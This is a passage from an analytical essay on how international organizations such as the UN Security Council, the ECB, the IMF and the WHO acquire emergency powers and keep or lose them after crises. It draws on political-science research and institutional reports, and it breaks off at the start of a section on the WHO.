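An existing organization already has a legal basis, a budget, staff and an agreed division of votes among governments, all of which a new one would need. It may also be the only organization that governments can lawfully use at short notice. For example, the EU treaty allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks by a unanimous vote, whereas creating a new bank supervisor with similar powers might have required another treaty.

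Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, examined how 75 organizations responded to the first wave of the pandemic, from March to June 2020. Organizations with large secretariats or broad mandates were more likely to take on new tasks or create new policy instruments. But organizations in the fields most affected, such as health, trade and border management, were no more likely to expand than others. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body, started providing humanitarian aid. The World Trade Organization did little beyond updating its trade statistics, although the pandemic had badly disrupted world trade.

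Available staff therefore seem to matter more than a mandate that fits the crisis. The data may somewhat exaggerate the effect, because Debre and Dijkstra took them from the organizations' websites, and a large secretariat has more people to publicize its work.

Governments create new bodies when no existing one can lawfully do the job, or when they want closer control. Euro-area governments wanted a veto over each loan from the 2010 facility because it put their taxpayers' money at risk. But they still relied on three existing institutions, the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF, to negotiate and monitor the loan conditions. The three became known as the troika.

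Whether governments give an emergency task to a temporary or a permanent body also affects what happens after the crisis. In a permanent body, the task becomes part of ordinary work unless somebody decides to remove it. A temporary body can close, as the US Railroad Administration did after the First World War, but governments can also replace it with a permanent one. The European Financial Stability Facility stopped taking on new loan programs in 2013, but by then a permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism, had taken its place.

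### Who drives the expansion

Closer oversight can restrain an ambitious staff, but it does nothing about governments that want the body to have more power. Anyone hoping to prevent the next expansion therefore needs to know who was behind the last one. Four questions help:

1. Who proposed the new power?
2. Who could have blocked it?
3. Whose preferences changed during the crisis?
4. Did the body act before it had permission?

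An expansion looks agent-driven if the staff had wanted it for years, proposed it, and acted before seeking approval, and if no government could stop it. It looks principal-driven if governments asked for it, could have refused it, and approved it in advance.

Each answer can mislead. Staff who need approval will propose only what they expect governments to accept, so their proposals may still reflect what governments want. Governments may also consent in private and let the staff take the blame in public. And governments' failure to reverse a power is weak evidence that they support it, because reversal may be nearly impossible.

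Every EU member state must agree to change the ECB's mandate, for example, and there were 27 of them in 2012. Suppose that each government has a 90 percent chance of wanting to take a power back, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 27 will want to is then 0.9²⁷, or about 6 percent. The same arithmetic applies to granting the power. A body that acts without a formal grant can therefore gain a power that its members would probably never have granted and will probably never withdraw. Real governments influence one another, so the true chances are higher than 6 percent, but the unanimity rule still makes both decisions harder.

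The questions also show where the principal-agent model fits badly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States drafted the Security Council's main resolution on terrorism, with occasional help from the United Kingdom, and any permanent member could have vetoed it. These answers suggest that principals were in control, but only a few of them were. The Council's principals are all the members of the UN, and most had no vote. As Kreuder-Sonnen argues, the conflict was between the states that controlled the Council and the states that had to obey it.

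### What makes emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen's 2019 essay in E-International Relations, *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, summarizes his theory of why some of these powers survive and others don't. An emergency power creates winners, who want to keep it, and losers, who want to end or limit it. Each side tries to persuade other governments, courts and the public. They argue mainly about proportionality, which here means whether the power is necessary and effective, and whether its harm to rights is acceptable.

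On this theory, skill in debate matters less than facts the audience can see for itself. The claim that a power is necessary is more convincing while people still think the crisis is severe, and the claim that it works is more convincing when there are clear signs of success. The complaint that it does too much harm is strongest when the power intrudes deeply on rights that nearly everyone recognizes. The theory predicts that the power will last if its defenders have the stronger arguments, and that the body will otherwise have to accept limits.

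In most of Higgs's explanations for American ratchets, a power lasts without continued persuasion, as the wartime power over gold did. An international body is weaker because it relies on its members to carry out its decisions. Members without the votes to repeal a power can still ignore it, or their courts can refuse to enforce it. The body therefore has reason to make concessions even when its formal authority is safe.

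### Lawmaking and blacklists at the Security Council

Before 2001, the Security Council mostly acted on particular conflicts, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Resolution 1373, which it adopted less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks, was not tied to a particular conflict and had no end date. It required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of people involved in terrorism, and tighten border controls. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a minority of UN members had ratified. The resolution made them binding on all states, including those that had not joined the treaty.

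The Council voted without public debate. Andrés Franco, the deputy ambassador of Colombia, then a temporary member, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

The main dispute came in 2004, when the Council proposed to legislate for all states again. Resolution 1540 would require them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Many states objected, including Brazil, India and Pakistan. They argued that the Charter gave the Council no authority to legislate, and that the same body should not both make rules and enforce them. Supporters replied that such weapons in the hands of terrorists were the greatest danger to mankind, and dismissed the objections as "legal niceties". The Council adopted the resolution with few changes. In 2014 it legislated on people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups,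 and met hardly any opposition from governments.

The UN Security Council's blacklists began in 1999 as sanctions against the Taliban government of Afghanistan. In 2002, Resolution 1390 extended them to suspected associates of al-Qaeda anywhere in the world. A committee of Council members decided whom to list, and states then froze those people's assets and stopped them from traveling. People on the list could not appeal to a court or any other independent body. In 2009 a Canadian court compared their situation to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*.

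The UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because he had been given no real chance to learn of the evidence against him or answer it. The court had no jurisdiction over the Security Council, but if the EU could not lawfully enforce a listing, its members would have to break either EU law or their UN obligations.

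In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. Until 2011, all fifteen members of the committee had to agree to remove a name. The Council then changed the rule so that if the ombudsperson recommended removal, all fifteen had to agree to keep the name, though any member could send the case to the full Council. If each member independently had a 90 percent chance of wanting to keep a name, and no one referred the case, the committee would almost never remove it under the old rule but would remove it about 79 percent of the time under the new one. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, and he won his final case in the European court the next year.

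| | Lawmaking | Blacklists |
|---|---|---|
| What the US and most permanent members wanted | To keep the power | To keep the power |
| Whose rights it most directly restricted | States | Named individuals |
| Main period of dispute | 2004 | 2006–2012 |
| Public sense of a terrorist emergency | Strong | Much weaker |
| Outcome | The Council used it again | The Council accepted limits |

Powerful states supported the blacklists and the lawmaking to much the same degree, so their support cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to proportionality. The blacklists took basic legal protections away from individuals, and the sense of emergency had faded by the time the dispute peaked. The lawmaking mainly restricted the freedom of states, while fear of another attack was still strong.

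Two things therefore changed at once, and a single comparison cannot show which mattered more. If the Kadi judgment had come in 2002, the blacklists might have survived unchanged, or the same objections might have succeeded against them.

Access to courts may be another explanation. Kadi could sue because a European regulation named him. No court could easily annul Resolution 1373 for governments that objected to it or for people who suffered under the national laws that followed. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that governments in smaller developing countries used the resolution against their domestic opponents. The harm to individuals may have been no less, but it was harder to trace to the Council. This fits his theory, which concerns harm that an audience can see. But besides influencing opinion, the judgments threatened to stop the sanctions from working in much of Europe.

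Objections from courts and campaigners may also have changed what some powerful states wanted. Britain and France had to obey the European court and may have stopped favoring the old procedure after 2008, though this needs checking. The permanent members also lost less than "rollback" might suggest, because the Council kept its list and lost only some of its discretion over who stayed on it. Their power may explain why the blacklists survived even as the objections led to a better procedure.

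The Council's lawmaking also survived only within limits. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a forum to which Kreuder-Sonnen contributed, describes how the Council made Resolution 1540 seem ordinary without relying on argument. The Council worked with established arms-control organizations and borrowed familiar routines, such as national reports and lists of best practices. It also punished no state for failing to comply, and some had still not submitted reports years after the six-month deadline.

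Other states have less reason to fight a power that its holder barely enforces, because it burdens them little. Heupel also cautions that states which accept one such resolution have not accepted a general right to legislate. The Council has used the power only on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign fighters. She calls it a reservoir that the permanent members cannot use while they are badly divided. This is still a ratchet, since the Council seems unlikely to have begun legislating when it did without the attacks, but its practical effect is smaller than the legal change suggests.

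### The ECB's bond programs

The EU treaty forbids the European Central Bank (ECB) to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. In May 2010, investors feared that Greece would default and that other countries would follow. Under its Securities Markets Program, the ECB began buying the bonds of troubled governments from investors who already held them. It said this was necessary for its interest-rate policy to work across the euro area. Critics replied that a government can borrow more cheaply from investors who expect to resell its bonds to the central bank, so the effect resembles a loan.

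Judged by the four questions, the 2010 program looks mainly agent-driven. Several governments had urged the ECB to act, but the decision belonged to its Governing Council, which consists of central bankers and takes no instructions from governments. The ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, said on May 6 that the council had not discussed buying government bonds. Four days later, the ECB announced the purchases, which no court had approved.

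The ECB also used its position to press for changes in national policy. In August 2011, Trichet wrote to Italy's prime minister to request spending cuts and labor-market reforms, and the ECB started buying Italian bonds a few days later. *The (self-)empowerment of the European Central Bank during the sovereign debt crisis* (2021) treats Trichet's letters to governments as a case in which the ECB gave itself emergency authority. It adds that the ECB influenced the design of the new bank supervision system, although governments formally created it. An international body can therefore help shape the powers that governments formally grant it.

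The 2012 bond-buying program is harder to classify. In July 2012, Trichet's successor, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions, under which it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's short-term bonds. The country first had to accept the conditions of a European Stability Mechanism program, and the governments that financed the mechanism had to agree to each program. Germany could therefore effectively block the bond purchases for a particular country, although it could not stop the ECB from announcing Outright Monetary Transactions.

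| Question | Program of 2010 | Program of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | The ECB, under pressure from some governments | The ECB |
| Who could block it? | A majority of the Governing Council | The same majority; creditor governments could block its use |
| Whose preferences changed? | Mainly the ECB's | The ECB's and the German government's |
| Did action precede permission? | Yes | The announcement did; a court approved the program in 2015 |

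Kreuder-Sonnen finds that most euro-area governments, including Germany's, supported the ECB's interventions behind the scenes. The German members of the Governing Council strongly opposed them, but they represented the independent German central bank, not Chancellor Angela Merkel. In 2012, creditor and debtor governments both backed the new program. The creditors had a political reason to let the ECB take the lead. In a survey from early that year, cited by Heupel and colleagues, Germans opposed payments to overindebted EU countries by 61 percent to 28.

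Howarth and Quaglia disagree in *Writing its own Rulebook*, arguing that the ECB escaped its principals' control by adopting tools that directly contradicted the preferences of at least some member states. Both accounts could be accurate, because the ECB has many principals, and an action that most of them welcome may still go against the wishes of a few. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give the minority. Evidence of what each government said in private before the announcement would help, since a government that approves a decision already made may have preferred something else.

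The proportionality theory fits the survival of the 2012 program fairly well. Many people thought the euro might break up, so the claim of necessity was credible. The program also seemed to work before the ECB had spent anything. Spain's ten-year borrowing costs fell from more than 7 percent in late July to a little over 5 percent by the end of the year. Opponents also had arguments about rights, because the loan conditions cut pensions, wages and public health care in debtor countries. But these cuts affected many people at once and came through national laws, which made them harder to challenge than the freeze on Kadi's bank account.

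The ECB ended its 2010 bond-buying program in September 2012, after buying more than €200 billion of bonds. Ten years later, it had bought no bonds under its 2012 program. But the European Court of Justice had upheld that program in 2015, largely deferring to the ECB's expertise, and the legal precedent outlasted the crisis. In July 2022 the ECB announced the Transmission Protection Instrument, which lets it buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs rise without good economic reason. The country must meet several conditions, but it does not need a European Stability Mechanism program, so creditor governments no longer have the same veto.

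The power to set terms for individual governments mostly lapsed. Ireland, Portugal, Cyprus and Greece had all left their loan programs by August 2018. Kreuder-Sonnen's 2019 article cites the troika's veto over Greek legislation as an emergency power that persisted, but the loan program that gave the troika this veto had already ended.

Of the powers the ECB kept, its authority to support particular countries under pressure is a better candidate for a ratchet than its purchases of government bonds across the euro area, because the euro's founders had tried to rule out something very similar to that support. The ECB began the wider purchases in 2015 because inflation was too low, as central banks in other rich economies had done, and it would probably have started them at some point without the euro crisis.

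### Six cases and the missing ones

Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, tests his theory on six cases and concludes that it does exceptionally well against rival explanations based on state power and institutional design:

| Emergency power | Crisis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council lawmaking | September 11 attacks | Kept |
| Security Council blacklists | September 11 attacks | Restricted |
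| Bailout loans and the troika | Euro crisis | Kept |
| ECB support for government borrowing | Euro crisis | Kept |
| WHO emergency measures | SARS, 2003 | Kept |
| WHO emergency measures | Swine flu, 2009 | Restricted |

Six cases are too few to conclude that international bodies keep two-thirds of their emergency powers. Even if the cases were independent and drawn at random, four out of six would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent. They are not independent, since they come from only four crises, and the WHO's actions in 2009 built on powers it had gained after SARS. Kreuder-Sonnen also selected only cases in which a body had used emergency powers, which is reasonable for studying what happens to such powers but cannot show how often crises produce them.

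Any general claim about ratchets depends heavily on that frequency. If these six cases came from twelve serious crises, and each crisis could have produced one leap, a third of the crises led to a lasting power. If they came from sixty, fewer than 7 percent did, though the theory would be equally correct about the six cases.

The theory also does not fully separate the effects of arguments from those of power. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the survival of the bailout powers to institutional as well as persuasive advantages, so the blacklists provide the clearest evidence that arguments matter independently. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to decide afterward that the winning side had the more credible case. A stronger test would measure the public's fear of a threat and its view of an emergency power's drawbacks while the outcome was still uncertain.

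Vabulas's (2020) review of the book, *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, raises two further objections. The first is that a lasting power may just be a sensible reform, if the crisis showed that the old rules were inadequate. That is true, but it bears more on whether to regret the power than on whether a ratchet occurred. The second is that the theory may amount to little more than the claim that small changes last and large ones do not. The Security Council's lawmaking fits that reading poorly, because binding every state was a large legal change, though a lightly enforced one.

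Vabulas also asks about crises in which international bodies did not expand their powers. Covid-19 was one such crisis for the Security Council. The Council had declared the Ebola outbreak of 2014 a threat to international security, and Covid-19 was a far larger danger. Yet according to Climate Diplomacy, it stayed silent for weeks while its members struggled to agree on whether to act. After three months it endorsed the UN secretary-general's call for a global ceasefire, and it gained no new powers. Necessity was easy to argue, but the permanent members were divided. Their agreement may therefore be needed for an expansion of power, even if it does not determine whether the expansion lasts.

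Heupel and colleagues cite Europe's migration crisis of the mid-2010s as another emergency that weakened international cooperation. EU governments agreed in 2015 to relocate 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, but several refused to take part, and only about 35,000 people moved under the plan. Still, in 2016 the EU gave its border agency, Frontex, a larger mandate. A researcher could count the same crisis as a failure or an expansion, depending on which body they examine and how long they wait.

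Debre and Dijkstra's study of Covid-19 avoids some of these problems because it covers 75 organizations regardless of how they responded. In the first wave, 22 did nothing or only issued statements, 35 worked within their existing tasks and instruments, and 18 took on new tasks or created new instruments. So about three-quarters did not expand in this sense, even in a worldwide emergency. The share that expanded is lower because the study includes some organizations that the pandemic hardly concerned, such as the International Whaling Commission.

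Not all of the 24 percent that expanded gained authority, because the study also counts new funding schemes and other activities that compelled nobody. The study stops in June 2020, so it cannot show which changes lasted. Vabulas proposes a fuller collection of cases, including those in which a body could have used emergency powers but did not. She also suggests studying informal groups of states, which have fewer rules about who must account for their decisions. Governments that handled a crisis through such a group might exercise a good deal of authority together, but a list of formal organizations would show no new powers.

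## New duties approved by member states: the IMF after 2008

The International Monetary Fund mostly asked its members before taking on new duties, whereas the ECB announced its crisis bond purchases before any court had approved them. The Fund lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and it regularly reviews the economies of all its members, which now number 191. Each member pays a quota, which largely determines how many votes it has. An Executive Board represents the members and takes most decisions, while a managing director heads the staff. The Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, limits what the Board can approve.

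After 2008 the Fund gained money, new kinds of loans and broader authority to examine its members. The Board's approval shows that governments consented to these changes, but not whether they wanted them or only accepted what the staff proposed.

### The Fund before the crisis

Before 2008, few countries wanted the Fund's loans, and many officials believed the world economy had become permanently calmer. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, said in 2006 that no developed economy had needed the Fund's help for many years and that many emerging economies probably wouldn't need it either. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Response to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2014), the Fund was in the middle of a major downsizing when the crisis broke out, and lost many experienced staff. It had also failed to warn of the weaknesses behind the crisis, and some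 large emerging economies thought they had too little say in how it was run.

Members had last agreed a general increase in quotas in 1998, and reviews in 2003 and 2008 had not produced another. Without the crisis, the Fund might therefore have stayed the same size or even shrunk. But its resources were at a historic low relative to the world economy, so part of the growth that followed was catching up with it.

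### More money, mostly borrowed

In September 2008 the Fund could lend about $250 billion. Some $210 billion of this came from quotas and the rest from standing credit lines with certain members. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, agreed on a plan to raise more. The committee of ministers that guides the Fund endorsed the plan later that month. The money came in three waves of borrowing, as the IMF Independent Evaluation Office describes:

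| Date | New source of money | Approximate credit capacity |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | None yet | $250 billion |
| March 2010 | Loans from individual members | $460 billion |
| March 2011 | A larger standing credit line | $725 billion |
| Late 2013 | More loans from individual members | $1 trillion |

If the Fund's capacity had grown by 5 percent a year from 2008, it would have reached only about $320 billion by 2013, so the crisis must explain most of the increase. In August 2009 the Fund also issued $250 billion of special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that members can exchange for currency. This increased the total stock of SDRs tenfold.

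The extra money made the Fund bigger but gave it no new powers, since it already had the authority to lend. By 2014 borrowing supplied about 70 percent of the Fund's credit capacity, and the creditors kept some control over it. The largest credit line could be opened for only six months at a time, and only if creditors with 85 percent of the votes agreed. They had agreed at every deadline since April 2011. These renewals may have become as routine as those of American national emergencies, but the Fund needed its creditors' consent, whereas an American president can renew an emergency alone.

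The Fund's permanent funding took longer to increase. Members agreed in December 2010 to double quotas, but the change took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it. The United States can effectively veto major decisions because they need 85 percent of the votes and it holds about 16 percent, as GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* explains. The delay affected control of the Fund more than its lending capacity, because the new quotas would give emerging economies a larger share of the votes, while several creditors planned to reduce their credit lines once quotas rose.

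### Loans with fewer conditions

The Fund has the most power over a government when it sets conditions for a loan. In March 2009 the Board doubled normal borrowing limits and relaxed the conditions. It abolished a category of binding reform targets and told staff to ask only for measures critical to a program's success. Loans approved from 2008 to 2011 carried far fewer structural conditions than those of 1997 to 2000, although the number rose somewhat as the crisis went on. Four of the early European loans were three to five times larger, relative to the borrower's economy, than the Fund's 1997 loans to Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea. The comparison leaves out Greece, where the troika's conditions were severe.

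The Board also created the Flexible Credit Line. A country with strong policies can qualify in advance and then draw the money without meeting further conditions. Mexico, Poland and Colombia signed up in 2009 for a total of nearly $80 billion.

Five years later none of the three had drawn on the money, and no other country had joined them. Their officials told the evaluation office that the credit line had calmed markets, and they wanted to keep it until the Fund declared that global risks had subsided. Some other governments worried that the credit line tied up money for too long. But the Fund could not easily push a country out, because investors might take its departure as bad news. Poland gave up its credit line in 2017. An emergency measure can evidently be hard to end even when its users never draw on the money, because part of its value is that the money is available.

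In Higgs's account of the United States, officials used compulsion to avoid spending money. The Fund relied less on compulsion outside the euro area, and it spent more. It could not conscript anyone, and it was trying to persuade governments to borrow from it even though many of them distrusted it.

### A wider remit for surveillance

The Fund's scope grew mainly through surveillance, its regular examination of members' economies. Until the mid-1990s these reviews covered budgets, interest rates, trade and exchange rates, but seldom banks. After the Mexican crisis of 1994–95, staff began to examine financial systems more routinely. In 1999 the Fund and the World Bank launched a joint program to assess financial stability. Surveillance was already expanding before 2008, though largely because of earlier crises.

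In October 2009 the committee of ministers asked the Fund to review its mandate, and *The Fund's Mandate* (2010), a staff paper, described how the Articles had become outdated. The duty to watch over the world economy as a whole rested on half a sentence about the "international monetary system". That term covers exchange rates, reserves and payments between countries, but banks only indirectly. When reviewing a single country, staff could discuss a policy only if it affected that country's own stability through its balance of payments. If American interest rates pushed up asset prices in Asia without harming the United States, the review of the United States was poorly suited to raising the problem.

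Amending the Articles requires approval from three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, while most Board decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. Staff recommended using Board decisions wherever possible, and the Integrated Surveillance Decision of 2012 took that route. *The IMF and Its Mandate* (Towe 2024), a background paper for the evaluation office, explains that the decision's main effects were to spell out the Fund's responsibility for examining each member's financial policies and to require reviews to consider how a country's policies affect other countries. Staff could now raise the effect of American interest rates on Asia, but the Fund still could not order the United States to change those rates.

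The Fund did not gain two stronger powers that would have required an amendment. It cannot make governments hand over confidential data on individual banks. Staff considered this data crucial for understanding how a crisis might spread, but thought an amendment to require it was unlikely to win broad support. The Fund also has no general authority to approve or forbid controls on capital flows. In 2012 the Board instead adopted guidance on when staff should recommend such controls, which relaxed the Fund's long-standing opposition to them. The need for an amendment seems to have been a real barrier, even soon after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

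### How stability assessments became mandatory

In a stability assessment, a team of experts examines how well a country supervises its banks and whether its financial system could withstand a severe shock. The assessments were voluntary at first, and most took place in emerging and developing countries. The United States and some other large economies avoided them, so the Fund had never assessed the US financial system, where the crisis began in 2007.

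In November 2008 the G20's leaders promised that their countries would undergo an assessment every five years. The promise was political and did not change the Fund's mandate. Staff and management had long wanted to make the assessments compulsory, and now they had reason to expect the Board's support. They raised the idea in the mandate paper of January 2010 and developed it in another paper in March. The Board approved a formal proposal in August.

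The decision covered 25 members with important financial sectors. Staff had to argue that the existing Articles allowed it, and that singling out these countries did not breach the principle of treating all members alike. They therefore chose countries by the size of their financial sectors and those sectors' links with others abroad. Towe points out that drawing up the list still took considerable judgment.

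Staff had proposed an assessment every three years to spot new risks early. The Board settled on five years, partly because of the cost and partly because some of the largest shareholders wanted to keep to the G20's timetable.

Staff did not ask for the shorter interval again in 2013, when the Board next revised the program, but the list of countries grew. By 2021, 32 members had to undergo an assessment every five years and another 15 every ten years. The total workload can be compared by working out how many assessments each schedule requires in an average year:

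| Schedule | Members covered | Assessments per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff proposal, 2010 | 25 every three years | 8.3 |
| Board decision, 2010 | 25 every five years | 5.0 |
| Rules by 2021 | 32 every five years, 15 every ten | 7.9 |

The first row is based on the assumption that the staff's proposal would have covered the same 25 members. By 2021 the program was nearly as large as the one the Board had rejected in 2010, but it covered almost twice as many countries. The Board's original limit still applied to the largest financial centers.

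In 2014 the evaluation office had recommended that the Fund instead concentrate on the five to seven financial centers that could endanger the whole world and update their assessments every year. That would have required about as much work as the Board's original schedule. There was a good case for assessing fewer countries more often, because a country on a five-year schedule can go through an entire lending boom between assessments. Extending the list brought more governments under the obligation but did not shorten the time between assessments.

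The change also had drawbacks for others. World Bank staff resented the Fund's separate role in what had been a joint program. Poorer countries received less attention because the mandatory assessments took up much of a limited budget. In 2017 the Fund began offering these countries a similar service, paid for by donors.

The assessment is "mandatory" only in the sense that a government on the list must undergo it. The government can still withhold data on individual banks and ignore the recommendations. Even so, governments that had refused assessment for years must now accept it. IMF staff had wanted this requirement before the crisis but did not get it, which suggests that the crisis caused the change, at least for the largest economies.

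### The G20 and the staff

One explanation for the Fund's new duties is that the most powerful governments asked for them. In November 2008 the G20 called on the Fund to get better at identifying weaknesses in the financial system. The next year it asked for a regular early-warning exercise and proposals to fill gaps in financial data. It also launched the plan to raise more money. This explains the timing of the changes, why countries that had avoided stability assessments accepted them, and why the Board chose five years instead of three.

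Towe finds that staff and management were the main drivers of the Fund's work on finance, though the G20 gave them an important push just after the crisis. The later additions to the list of mandatory assessments, for example, seem to have come from the staff. In 2010 the G20 asked the Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements to work together on policies that protect the financial system as a whole. The Fund soon took the lead in linking these policies with ordinary economic policy. When the ministers' committee mentioned the subject in its statements, it was mostly welcoming work that staff had already done or begun.

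The staff also had a motive to expand the Fund's lending. In a 2010 paper, they warned that national governments and regional bodies would take over crisis lending if the Fund could not lend faster and on a larger scale. This had already happened once, when the US Federal Reserve got dollars to major emerging economies before the Fund did.

Towe's evidence has limits. He interviewed serving and retired Fund staff and officials from other organizations, and people tend to remember their own initiatives better than other people's. He also counts how often official statements mentioned financial surveillance, but a large shareholder can press for something privately through its director on the Board. He is probably right about the later extensions, though, because the G20 had promised assessments only for its own members and the list covered 47 jurisdictions by 2021.

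The Board sometimes rejected or delayed proposals. Directors turned down the first draft of a financial surveillance strategy in 2012, and the next year some of them urged the Fund to be cautious when advising on system-wide financial policies. They were even stricter about spending, and the Fund's administrative budget hardly grew as its scope expanded. For about ten years the Fund budgeted for no real growth in running costs, until the Board in 2022 allowed increases of 2 percent a year for three years. A 2021 review included a request for 24 more staff to work on links between finance and the wider economy. The Board endorsed the work but postponed the decision on staffing.

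A tight budget restrains the Fund less than it appears to, because staff can raise money elsewhere. Towe objects that when donors paid for the assessments in poorer countries, only some members ended up overseeing core Fund work that the whole Board would normally control.

The mandatory assessments were the joint work of IMF staff and member governments. Staff proposed them, and governments that could have blocked the proposal changed their minds because of the crisis. The Board then approved a weaker version before the change took effect.

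### Climate, gender and digital money

The Fund expanded its work again in the early 2020s, after the financial crisis had eased, by adopting strategies on digital money, climate change and gender. It had not traditionally treated any of these as central to economic stability.

Digital money is the clearest case of staff and management taking the initiative. Most of the G20's requests in this field went to the Financial Stability Board. The Fund's early work began largely with questions from its own management, according to Towe's interviews. In 2018 the Board endorsed a general agenda on financial technology. But when it considered a strategy for digital money in 2021, the equivalent of 15 full-time staff were already working on the subject. The strategy included a request for another 50 to 75. Many directors preferred a smaller, gradual increase that depended on how the market developed.

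Members were more active in asking for work on climate, and *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reports that the Fund expanded its coverage as this demand grew. The Articles do not mention climate change, but the office considers them flexible enough to cover its economic risks. The Board adopted a climate strategy in 2021 and in 2022 set up the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which makes long-term loans to help countries deal with problems such as climate change. Under the Fund's gender strategy, also from 2022, staff should discuss gaps between men and women when these significantly affect a country's economic stability.

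The Fund can evidently take on new subjects without a crisis. Its work on digital money is a better example of this than the trust. The Board discussed the digital money strategy during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the work had begun years earlier and for other reasons. The trust relies on SDRs that richer members lent to it after the Fund issued a large new batch during the pandemic.

The financial crisis still made these additions easier. Staff justified the digital money strategy partly by citing the Integrated Surveillance Decision, which the Board had adopted after the crisis. Its wording was broad enough to support work on a technology that had little to do with the crisis. Emergencies can therefore have lasting effects through general rules, as well as through the agencies and clients that defend an existing program. A rule written in response to one problem can later authorize work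 on others, and each addition then looks like a routine application of the rule.

Financial stability assessments became compulsory, but countries can decline most of the IMF's work on climate, gender and digital money, which consists of advice, research and loans. International bodies may therefore be able to take up new subjects without a crisis, though a crisis may be important in getting powerful members to accept new obligations. The largest economies avoided the assessments until 2008, which fits this explanation, but a few cases from one organization cannot establish it.

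### The American push to narrow the Fund

In April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Fund of "mission creep". He complained that work on climate, gender and social issues was crowding out its work on economic stability (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Reforms needed at IMF and World Bank, US Treasury Secretary says*). He also wanted it to be firmer with borrowers and to refuse some loans. The next day the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that the Fund was a membership organization and would take up the American concerns (Business Recorder, *IMF will incorporate US concerns in its policies, Georgieva says*).

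Changes followed within months. That October, in a statement to the joint Development Committee (2025) of the Fund and the World Bank, the United States welcomed the Fund's move to fold its climate and gender units into one unit for broader economic policy. It added that management had removed "non-core issues" from the Board's work program. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), which campaigns for reform of both institutions, said instead that the Fund had shut the two units down.

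Other parts of the climate work have survived. On September 28, 2026, the IMF (2026) completed its first review of a loan to Liberia from the Resilience and Sustainability Trust. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2026), Georgieva welcomed the evaluation office's favorable report on climate but said any follow-up had to be consistent with the Fund's resources.

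The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that members with about a third of the quotas wanted to scale back the climate work. When the Board discussed the report in May 2026, most directors wanted to keep supporting the work, while a few thought that it might have displaced the Fund's core work, according to the office's summary of the meeting. So a minority, led by the largest shareholder, had already obtained a partial rollback. This may have been easier because management could merge two staff units and shorten a work program without changing the Fund's legal mandate. Closing the trust would be harder, because the Board created it and it has outstanding loans.

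The United States also had financial leverage. Members approved another increase in quotas in 2023, but the United States had still not ratified it by April 2026 (Bretton Woods Project, 2026). There is no direct evidence that management made cuts to win ratification, but it had an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel. GZERO Media reports that some members felt a softer pressure to avoid discussing climate at all.

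Washington wants the Fund to do less in some areas and more in others. In October 2026 Bessent said that it was "making progress at getting back to basics" but had to go further (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). He named the trust's loans as an example of lower-value work that it could reduce. He also wanted the Fund to do more on trade imbalances, including the effects of exchange rates and government subsidies. This would suit the United States in its dispute with China, and how a member defines the "core" of the Fund's mandate depends partly on that member's interests.

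Bessent said that the Fund had enough resources. According to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026), the Fund's outstanding and promised loans on April 30, 2026 came to about SDR 144 billion (roughly $200 billion) from its general account, plus SDR 27 billion for poorer countries. These figures measure how much of the Fund's lending power members were using, so they are not comparable with its $1 trillion credit capacity in 2013. The Fund had approved $40 billion in loans to 18 countries over the preceding year.

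The American campaign has mostly spared the duties the Fund acquired because of the financial crisis. Bessent praised the Fund's move toward "more risk-based financial sector surveillance", and in April 2026 the chair of the ministers' committee looked forward to a review that would make stability assessments more focused and cost-effective, according to the IMF (2026). The Fund has also kept taking up new subjects. For its 2026 annual meetings it was working with the World Bank on a plan to fight online fraud, and was also studying the economic effects of AI, according to The Nation Thailand's *Road to Bangkok 2026* (2026).

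## Emergency practice written into law: the WHO since SARS

During the SARS epidemic of 2003, staff of the World Health Organization (WHO) warned travelers to stay away from several cities and regions without clear authority to do so, whereas IMF staff got the Executive Board's approval before they made stability assessments compulsory. In 2005 the WHO's members put much of its emergency practice into law. They have granted the organization much less new authority after later crises.

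Those members meet each year as the World Health Assembly, which can make international law by adopting treaties or regulations. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Regulations, which the Assembly can adopt only on a few subjects, including the spread of disease, bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation before a deadline. The International Health Regulations are the Assembly's main body of law on epidemics.

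### A list of three diseases

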